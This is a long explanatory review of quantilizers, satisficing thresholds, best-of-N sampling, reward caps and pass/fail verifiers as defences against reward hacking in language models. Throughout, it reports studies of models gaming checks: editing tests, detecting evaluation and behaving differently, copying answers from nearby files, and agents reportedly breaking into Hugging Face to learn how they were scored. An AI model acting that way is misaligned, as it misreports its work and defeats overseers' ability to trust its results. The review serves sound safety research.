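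A language model trained only to predict what people write may be the nearest substitute, but the guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is r times as likely as people to produce a harmful action, the limit on the harm from that action grows to r/q times the human level. If the model can produce an action that no person would take, observing people's behaviour gives no limit on the harm from it. The data can also include plenty of fraud and carelessness, and a quantilizer will make these more common if they score well.

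The base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve. Finding an action in the top millionth takes around a million draws, and the limit on hidden harm rises by the same factor. Taylor's design suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough, but it would be a poor way to look for an idea that nobody has come close to having. For language models, a common approximation to quantilizing is to draw several answers and keep the best.

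### Likely steps, unlikely plans

The guarantee covers a single draw. If an agent draws afresh at every step, a sequence of n actions can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would be if people chose the actions. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, it can be up to ten billion times as likely.

Suppose the courier should rest after each of the day's ten deliveries, and experienced couriers skip one rest in ten. Skipping a rest saves time and so raises the score. Skipping one is harmless, but skipping all ten is dangerous. If couriers decide on each rest independently, they skip all ten about once in ten billion days. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately after each delivery skips all ten every day, even though couriers often skip a single rest.

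One remedy is to pick a plan for the whole day at random, all at once. The chance of missing all ten rests is then at most one in a billion. But the courier gives up most of the time saved, because the top tenth of human days averages fewer than three missed rests. An agent that has to react to what it finds may also be unable to plan a whole day or year in advance.

Drawing separately at each step is safe if hidden costs simply add up, because the total then stays within 1/q times the human total. If the costs depend on the agent's state, a designer can instead limit how often the agent enters each state compared with people, and a computer can efficiently find the best policy within that limit. But the state has to include whatever the cost depends on, such as the number of rests missed so far in the courier example. If the designer leaves that out, an exhausted courier and a fresh one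 are in the same state, and the limit doesn't prevent the exhaustion.

### A maximizer with a few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a short list of options. Picking the best of 100 random plans gives roughly a plan from the top 1%, and identifying that plan among the 100 takes about 7 bits. For the top millionth, it takes about 20. Quantilizing with q = 2⁻ⁿ should then be about as dangerous as letting a maximizer send an n-bit message. By this argument, quantilizing isn't safe enough if restricting an AI's output to short messages isn't.

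The equivalence holds if the base distribution covers all possible computer programs and favours short ones. A dangerous program with a short description then has a substantial base probability, and a moderately small q is enough to select it. Taylor proposed starting from human behaviour instead, where 20 bits of selection can only pick out one of about a million things that people might do. Most dangerous programs are not among those things. The objection does show that a smaller q means more optimization, so a very small q brings back most of the danger.

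### When every high score is harmful

Some proxies score harmful actions so highly that the top fraction contains nothing else. If one courier in ten scans every parcel at the depot, and this always scores higher than honest work, a 0.1-quantilizer cheats every day. The theorem still holds. If cheating does 2 units of hidden harm to the employer, the average harm across couriers is 0.2, and the limit is 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is exactly the harm the quantilizer does. A larger q would make cheating less frequent, but eliminating it would require a better proxy.

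A designer who distrusts the highest scores could discard those too. In the example with three answers, dropping the top 2% and drawing from just below it would produce answer A every time, with a quality of 0.9. The ordinary quantilizer keeps the top scores because its guarantee assumes that every action is equally suspect. Under that assumption, discarding the best scores gives up reward without improving the worst case. Discarding them makes sense only if the designer has reason to believe that the proxy's errors grow faster than its scores.

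The designer therefore needs an estimate of the base cost to choose q. Careful audits of a sample of human actions can provide one if the harm is common and mild, but they are much less useful if it is rare and severe. A harm of 200 that occurs once in 10,000 actions also gives a base cost of 0.02, and an audit of 1,000 actions would miss it about 90% of the time.

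## Do language models game a score less when they stop short of its maximum?

Best-of-N sampling, a rough form of quantilizing, is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Developers usually train the reward model on people's comparisons of answers, as in RLHF, so its score is a proxy for answer quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, warns that picking the top-scoring of N answers can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the answers is one the reward model overrates. Settling would mean taking the first answer that scores well enough, or giving no credit for scores above some level, and researchers have tried versions of both.

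### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose all the answers are worth 0, and each score contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will then score about 2.5 on average, although it is worth nothing. This is the optimizer's curse, where an option chosen for its high estimate tends to be overestimated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

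An agent that takes the first answer scoring above 1 overestimates that answer by about 1.5 on average. The size of the pool doesn't affect this error, because the agent stops looking once it finds such an answer.

| Rule | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.2 |
| First above 1 | 1.5 |
| First above 2 | 2.4 |
| First above 3 | 3.3 |

A threshold limits the error but doesn't remove it, and a threshold of 3 leads to as large an overestimate as picking the best of 1,000.

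A maximizer can overestimate its answer by more and still choose a better one. Suppose the answers' true values have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. The first answer to score above 1 scores about 1.8 and has a true value of about 0.9. Settling improves the result only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those with moderately high scores.

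### When drawing more answers makes the choice worse

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how this can happen when each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one. The average scores of the right and wrong answers largely decide the outcome when there are few answers, but the extremes decide it when there are many, so the group whose scores are more spread out then wins.

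If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, best-of-N improves at first and later gets worse when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations.

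Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then N\* is e², or about 7. The table compares best-of-N with taking the first answer above a threshold.

| Rule | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| One answer, unchecked | 50% |
| Best of 5 | 65% |
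| Best of 100 | 45% |
| Best of 1,000 | 21% |
| First above 1 | 66% |
| First above 3 | 50% |
| First above 4 | 26% |

Here a modest threshold does slightly better than picking the best of N answers, for any N, and it stays at 66% however many answers are available. A threshold of 4 is nearly as bad as picking the best of 1,000, so settling helps only if the threshold is in the range where a high score is still good evidence.

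Wrong answers might vary more because some of them are strange. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a large N brings in unusual kinds of answers that the reward model saw too rarely in training to judge well.

Even when the highest-scoring answer is eventually right as the number of samples N grows, an imperfect reward model slows the improvement. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure falls roughly as e^(−Np), where p is the chance that a single answer is right. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the chance of failure falls only about as fast as an inverse power of N.

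### Finding where to stop

If quality rises and then falls, a designer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong, because if true quality goes up, down and up again as the score rises, the average can do the same. The result holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

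They studied three ways of choosing among N answers:

- **Best-of-N:** take the highest score, with N set at the estimated peak.
- **Soft best-of-N:** choose at random, with each answer's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the top one nearly always wins.
- **Best-of-Poisson:** draw N itself at random around a chosen average, then take the highest score.

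Randomizing N doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In their tests, quality under best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell as the average N grew. The benefit came from tuning, and randomizing N mainly gives the designer a single setting that closely approximates the best possible trade-off between scoring high and staying close to the original model.

Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial test from 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal to the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N did once N reached about 50.

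They also ran a more realistic test, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger reward model called AlpacaRM. Some of their training data had 25% of the labels flipped. True quality, as measured by AlpacaRM, again rose and then fell in some runs, and tuning any of the three methods found a good stopping point. When a proxy disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and used the original model.

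Tuning requires a sample of true scores, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also uses to calibrate its method. A designer can collect careful judgments for a sample and use the proxy for everything else, but this doesn't help if the careful judge misses the same problems as the proxy. Yano and colleagues estimate N\* without labels and stop at that point. They fit two normal distributions to the reward model's scores and assume that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers. This assumption fails when the reward model gives higher scores to a common kind of wrong answer.

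### Taking the first acceptable answer

A threshold needs a score with a fixed meaning, which ordinary reward models don't provide. They learn only which of two answers people prefer, so adding 10 points to every answer's score would fit the data equally well. The highest-scoring answer may therefore still be bad, only less bad than the others.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting the people who compare answers reject all of them. Their reward model learns

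R = ln(probability of choosing the answer / probability of rejecting everything)

An answer scores 0 if a person is as likely to choose it as to reject it, so a positive score means "acceptable". What counts as acceptable can differ between prompts, since people tolerate more in a poem than in a factual answer.

Their system draws answers in small batches and stops at the first batch that contains an answer above the threshold. If no answer passes, the cautious version gives none and can hand the question to a person. In a test based on film reviews, it made 70% fewer false accepts than best-of-N. Under best-of-N, false accepts rose from 104 in 1,000 prompts with one draw to 210 with N = 32. A version tuned for speed was 22% faster than best-of-N on average.

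This is the most direct test of satisficing among these studies, and it shows why it helps to let an agent return nothing. In the earlier case where every answer is worthless, an agent with 32 tries accepts one 99.6% of the time if its threshold is 1, but only 4% of the time if its threshold is 3. Raising the threshold makes the agent much less likely to accept a worthless answer, although any answer that passes is overrated by more. An agent that keeps drawing until an answer passes loses this protection.

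### Settling on harmlessness, maximizing helpfulness

A designer can also set thresholds for some goals and maximize another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a set level. It does this by adjusting the probabilities of the next word, or token, as the model writes.

The paper first tests whether an answer can be "harmless enough" that a higher score adds little. Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged whether answers in each score range were harmless. It judged more than 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score much further seemed to have little value. But GPT-4 still considered up to one in ten of those answers harmful,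 which is far too many for dangerous requests.

On helpfulness, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate was 22.3% better than that of a leading method that maximizes a weighted mix of the two goals. This rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, again the judge, found an answer at least as good as the baseline's. The leading method did better on harmlessness. As the threshold rose, SITAlign's harmlessness levelled off while its helpfulness kept falling.

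SITAlign's threshold applies to the average expected harmlessness over the possible next tokens, so an individual answer can fall well below it. The method also still maximizes the helpfulness score, so it could exploit errors in that score. The paper leaves whether satisficing reduces such overoptimization to future work.

### How errors grow as a model drifts

Many training methods reward a high score but penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

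Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this formula to calculate how much true reward is lost when the proxy's scores are wrong. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, the answer's weight is multiplied by e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. The loss in true reward therefore grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as the penalty gets weaker.

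They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss. With n models, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. The proof assumes that each model's errors average out to zero over different training runs. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share, such as overrating long answers.

In their experiments, with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, best-of-N came close to the highest possible score for a given distance from the original model, while two standard reinforcement learning methods scored well below it. But the reward model that picked the answers also graded them, so the result shows only that best-of-N is very efficient at raising that model's score, which doesn't help if the score is wrong.

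### Capping the reward

A cap makes every score above a set level count as that level, so the system gains nothing by scoring higher. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with weight λ makes no answer more than e^(B/λ) times as likely as it was under the original model. For B = 2 and λ = 1, that limit is about 7.4 times. A quantilizer also limits how much more likely any answer can become.

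Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested caps on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used ARGS, a method that scores the likeliest next tokens with a reward model and picks the one with the highest

log-probability under the original model + strength × reward

The model answered 1,000 prompts at each of four strengths from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the original model's. At a strength of 0.5, no reward hacking appeared even without a cap. At higher strengths, the uncapped reward kept rising while the win-or-tie rate against the original model dropped below 40%. A cap of 5 or 2 lowered the reward but raised the win-or-tie rate at these strengths. With a cap of 2, no reward hacking appeared at any strength tested.

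A cap works partly because of how ARGS breaks ties. When several tokens reach the cap, ARGS picks the one most likely under the original model, so it chooses the most ordinary acceptable continuation. Below the cap, it still favors tokens with higher rewards. The e^(B/λ) guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because ARGS always took the top token and Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token separately, which lets small changes at each step add up over a whole answer.

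Capping can also discard useful information. In another test, average reward was 2.95 for the original model, 3.10 with a different decoding method and no cap, and 2.96 with that method and a cap. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a cap blurs the difference between good and excellent answers. This evidence is weak because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the answers, so a method that games the score less should score lower.

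They also prove that when rewards must stay between 0 and B, the designer does best to give B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The best threshold equals the average value of the resulting model's answers. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With λ = 1, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to 23%. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%.

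The threshold here helps a maximizer by pushing the model harder towards what the user's reward model prefers, so the theorem doesn't prove that satisficing is optimal. The theorem also assumes that the reward model is correct, so it doesn't cover cases where the scores are wrong.

### How far the evidence goes

Only Rho and Lee tested an agent that stops at an acceptable answer, though their system still picks the best answer within each batch. SITAlign accepts good-enough results on some goals and maximizes another, and a capped agent maximizes up to the cap. The methods of Khalaf and colleagues also maximize, but the designer weakens the maximization by the right amount. Their results support the claim that less optimization can mean less gaming, but they don't show that a threshold is the best way to limit optimization.

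These studies usually used another model to judge quality. Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM as the ground truth, and GPT-4, which dates from 2023, judged SITAlign and the caps. Such a judge can share the reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident or long answers, and the evaluation then misses gaming that exploits them.

The models were also small and mostly old. Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 2023, and Zephyr-7B is from the same year. Wang and colleagues did try their threshold-based reward on a 27-billion-parameter model, where it raised the average reward from −7.74 to −6.31, against −6.80 for plain ARGS. But only a reward model scored those answers, so the test can't show whether the model gamed the score. None of these studies tried a threshold or a cap on a leading model of 2026. A more capable model may find errors in the score that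 a small one doesn't, and it may also produce more honest answers that pass.

### When training itself chases the score

All the thresholds and caps above act on a finished model's output. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied what happens when a model trains directly on the score. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games, into text for language models. In some of these games, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted.

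The first tests used larger models without any training on the games. In one game, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 observed points and 13 hidden points. In a simple version of the boat race, it kept stepping on and off one rewarded tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. These prompts didn't state the goal, so a model may have had a low hidden score partly because it misunderstood the task. Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its average hidden reward from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

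Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between the two, but a gap appeared after training. In the supervisor game, the largest model reached about 40 observed points and 25 hidden points. In the boat race, the two largest models earned about 22 observed points and almost no hidden points by moving back and forth over the same tile.

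The researchers tried several standard remedies: more precise feedback on individual steps, a longer memory of past moves, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for varied output. None changed the result, because the models found an easy source of reward early and never discovered the intended behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao didn't test a satisficing agent, but their results suggest how one would do. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 observed points by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. A threshold of 20 would accept both policies. An agent that stopped at the first policy to reach that threshold would probably go back and forth, since the models found that policy first.

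## Does a pass/fail check remove the motive to game?

The case for replacing an open-ended score with a pass/fail check is that an agent that can do the job properly then gains nothing by gaming, since scoring above the threshold earns it nothing more. But an agent that can't pass honestly still has a strong motive to game the check. The models that moved back and forth over one tile in the boat race were in a similar position, because they had never learned to complete laps.

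### Teachers and cutoffs

Suppose a school pays teachers $50 for each point of their class's average test score. Drilling students on old test questions adds 5 points without teaching them much, so any teacher who does it earns an extra $250. The school then switches to a flat bonus of $1,000 for any class that averages at least 60. A class's average varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

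| Class average without gaming | Chance of the bonus | Gain from drilling | Gain from cheating that guarantees a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98% | $21 | $23 |
| 58 | 34% | $381 | $655 |
| 45 | 0.1% | $21 | $999 |

Suppose each teacher would give up $100 to teach properly. All three would drill under the first scheme, but only the teacher just below the cutoff would drill under the second. The cutoff removes nearly all of the strong teacher's motive to game the test. The weakest teacher is too far behind for drilling to help, but has the most to gain from outright cheating.

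Something similar happened in Chicago, where in 1996 the public school system began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back students in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and barely rose the next, and where students' answers formed suspicious patterns. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. After the new rules came in, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low achievers but did not rise in classrooms with average or better students.

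In New York, students needed 55 or 65 points on exit exams that teachers at their own school graded. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school about a team that had exposed score inflation, reports that students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimate that teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short. The inflated scores made up only about 6% of all the tests.

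The New York teachers don't seem to have inflated scores for money. Dee and colleagues found that performance pay and school ratings couldn't explain the pattern, and they think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. With the cutoffs unchanged, inflation fell by about 80% when the state stopped schools from re-scoring exams just below the cutoff, and it disappeared when teachers from other schools did the grading.

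### When gaming is the easier way to pass

The argument for a cutoff shows that gaming brings no extra reward to an agent that can pass honestly, but not that the agent will prefer honest work. A courier fast enough to deliver every parcel on time may still find it easier to scan them all as delivered without leaving the depot.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a model gaming a check it could have passed honestly. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps. It noticed that a file near the task already held the answers and copied them in two steps. When the researcher removed that file, o3 did the work properly.

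The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, with the same shortcuts but longer honest solutions (a median of 23 steps instead of 12). All 13 models gamed the harder versions more often, including two that never gamed the standard ones.

| Model | Gaming on standard tasks | Gaming on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
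| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is hard to explain by chance. Gaming also rose sharply in tasks of five or more linked steps. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, so it is also the first where the agent can't tell whether honest work will pass.

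Removing the shortcuts helped most. Keeping the grader's files out of reach, enforcing strict output formats and verifying each step cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

For comparison, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an open-ended score to raise. Each agent had to build a model that predicts values in a table. Exploiting a flaw planted in the data could raise the agent's score on a public test, but the gain vanished on a hidden one. Half of the runs included a warning not to exploit such flaws.

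| Agent | Gaming without the warning | Gaming with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Overall, the agents gamed the score in 57.1% of runs, and the warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Six of the seven agents knew what they were doing, since they named the flaw or questioned their own method in the large majority of their gamed runs.

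These rates are far higher than those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where tasks are pass/fail. The cutoff may explain the gap, but the models and tasks also differed, and Prasad and colleagues planted their flaws. Settling the question would require running the same task with and without a pass/fail cutoff, which neither study did.

In one of their three tasks, the data were pure noise, so no honest method could beat a coin toss, yet the agents gamed it in only 16.3% of runs. The rate was low partly because, for this task, the judges didn't count an agent as gaming if it looked at the test answers but didn't use them in its final solution.

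### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

Some of the tasks were short programming problems, and others came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs in open-source software. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software bugs but only 2.9% of the short problems. When the tests contradicted each other, the cheating rates on the software bugs were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected when it was being tested and behaved differently.

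Among these impossible tasks, models cheated more on those whose original versions were easier. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models cheated more on harder tasks, but the two results are consistent. When honest work can't succeed, added difficulty can't lower its chance of success. It only makes the code harder to understand, and a model has to understand the code to cheat.

Several changes reduced the cheating:

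- **Stricter instructions.** Telling models to stop and explain if a test looked wrong cut GPT-5's rate on short problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software bugs, wording made much less difference.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting models read the tests without editing them kept performance up and stopped some of the cheating.
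- **A way out.** When models could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the software bugs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

A fallback action answers the objection to cutoffs by giving an agent that can't pass honestly an alternative to cheating or failing.

The less often cheats are caught, the larger the reward for admitting defeat has to be. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, getting caught loses 1 point and admitting defeat earns nothing. An agent that can't pass honestly then gains by cheating if the chance of getting caught is below half. When Zhong and colleagues had language models read the records of cheating runs, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on the software bugs. At 42%, cheating earns 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points on average, so giving 0.2 points for admitting defeat would make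 honesty the better choice. But an agent with less than a 20% chance of passing honestly would then do better to give up without trying.

### How accurate does the checker have to be?

In the cases so far, the agent knew it was cheating. A pass/fail check can also let through bad actions that nobody designed to get past it, and this happens surprisingly often when good actions are rare.

Suppose 1% of the actions an agent proposes are good, and the checker passes every good one and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 good ones pass and so do 495 bad ones, so only about 17% of the accepted actions are good. If the checker passes just 0.1% of bad actions, about 10 bad ones pass and the share rises to 91%.

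More attempts can't raise that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a good action after N attempts:

(pt/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = pt + f(1 − p)

p is the share of proposals that are good, t is the share of good proposals that pass, and f is the share of bad proposals that pass, so s is the share of all proposals that pass. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one proposal passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the upper limit is pt/s.

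| Attempts | 5% of bad actions pass | 0.1% pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 16.8% | 91.0% | Over 99.9% |

With the 5% checker, the agent ends up with a bad action about 5% of the time if it makes one attempt and 83% of the time if it can make 100. For 99% of accepted actions to be good, the checker could pass only about one in every 10,000 bad actions.

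*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on real code. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each programming problem. The problems' original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set determined whether solutions were correct. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many times they tried, because too many of the solutions that passed the original tests were wrong.

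Extra attempts could even do harm. Models solve easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. At that ratio, acting on a pass is worthwhile only if more than 80% of passing solutions are right. If errors are harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

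Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's passing solutions are still safer to accept, but the check adds much less assurance. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, then at these rates passing the tests raises the chance that a solution is right from 10% to 88% for the weak model and from 85% to 95% for the strong one.

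Checking twice helps only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of bad actions would together pass 0.25%, which would raise the share of good actions among those that pass in the first example from 17% to 80%. Real checkers aren't that independent. In data from eight language models that judged answers to math problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority vote over nine judgments raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The same vote did help on a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

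### Sound, cheap and hard to exploit

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) set three conditions for a checker. It should be sound, so that what it accepts tends to be true. Checking a candidate should take much less work than producing one. The checker should also be robust to optimization, so that an agent trained to pass it can't regularly do so with false claims. Reddy and Karmakar argue that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail the third condition under enough optimization pressure.

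An unsound checker reduces how much an agent gains from best-of-N sampling. If scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the agent gets a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect checker would give. In a simulation with N = 4,096 and a correlation of 0.5, it got 50.2% of that gain. At the same correlation, the agent would need nearly 3,000 candidates to match a perfect checker choosing among 16.

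Outside this model, a checker's correlation with the truth was a poor predictor of how much of the gain the agent got. When the candidates were small computer programs, a learned checker with a correlation of about 0.5 got the agent only about 32% of the gain at N = 4,096. Some language-model judges had a correlation of only 0.12 but delivered 74% of the gain at N = 32, because they were good at identifying the very best answers.

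### Training against a check

Developers widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. A program checks each of the model's answers, and the model gets a reward if the answer passes. The third condition matters most here, because training reinforces whatever gets past the check.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The check tested only whether the rule sorted those trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains, which passes the check without explaining anything. GPT-5 worded one of its lists to look like a rule.

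Models trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, did this repeatedly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained that way, never did. Of the 498 cases, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so it used part of its extra reasoning to find ways around the task.

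Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model, one with the original check and one with a stricter check. The stricter check renamed the trains before testing the rule, so that a list would fail but a real rule would still work. The copy trained with the original check increasingly learned to list trains, while the other showed almost no gaming. This is good evidence that the original check caused the gaming, though only for one kind of puzzle.

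*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which a model trained on deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. Training on one over-lenient checker reduced the model's true reward in every repetition. Rewarding only the final outcome also had a drawback, because those rewards levelled off within a few steps and left the model little more to learn from.

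Models don't learn to exploit every error in a checker. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that some studies found training robust to a checker's mistakes, while others found that training amplified them. Its own experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether the same mistake can be exploited on many different prompts, because the model is then rewarded for it more often than for a mistake that works on only one. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

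Evaluators have also found gaming in tests not designed to provoke it. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that o3 and other leading models had interfered with the scoring of research tasks. Palisade Research reported that reasoning models playing chess had gamed the setup. In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them.

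### When the check rejects good work

If an agent has only one attempt, a false rejection loses a good solution. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on its first try. Accepting only the fixes that a language-model judge approved lowered this to 25.1%, so the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. A strict standard became worthwhile with four or more attempts per bug.

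False rejections also bring back the motive to game. An agent whose correct work fails the check has the same reason to game it as one that can't do the work. Zhong and colleagues created this situation on purpose, but SWE-bench Verified already contained it by accident. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training. These two faults make each other worse, because when a test requires details that the instructions never mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while one that solves the problem from scratch fails.

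One response is to change what counts as passing. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison. A maintainer's standard covers more than tests do, so it should catch some false accepts, since Stroebl and colleagues found that code which wrongly passed its tests also tended to be less readable. But whether a change meets that standard is a matter of judgment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the result.

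Other researchers try to find a checker's faults before an agent does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many test inputs through the checker before training starts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, worked on research agents that run searches for show and ignore the results. Their training method alters the evidence and rewards the agent only if its assessment of that evidence changes to match.

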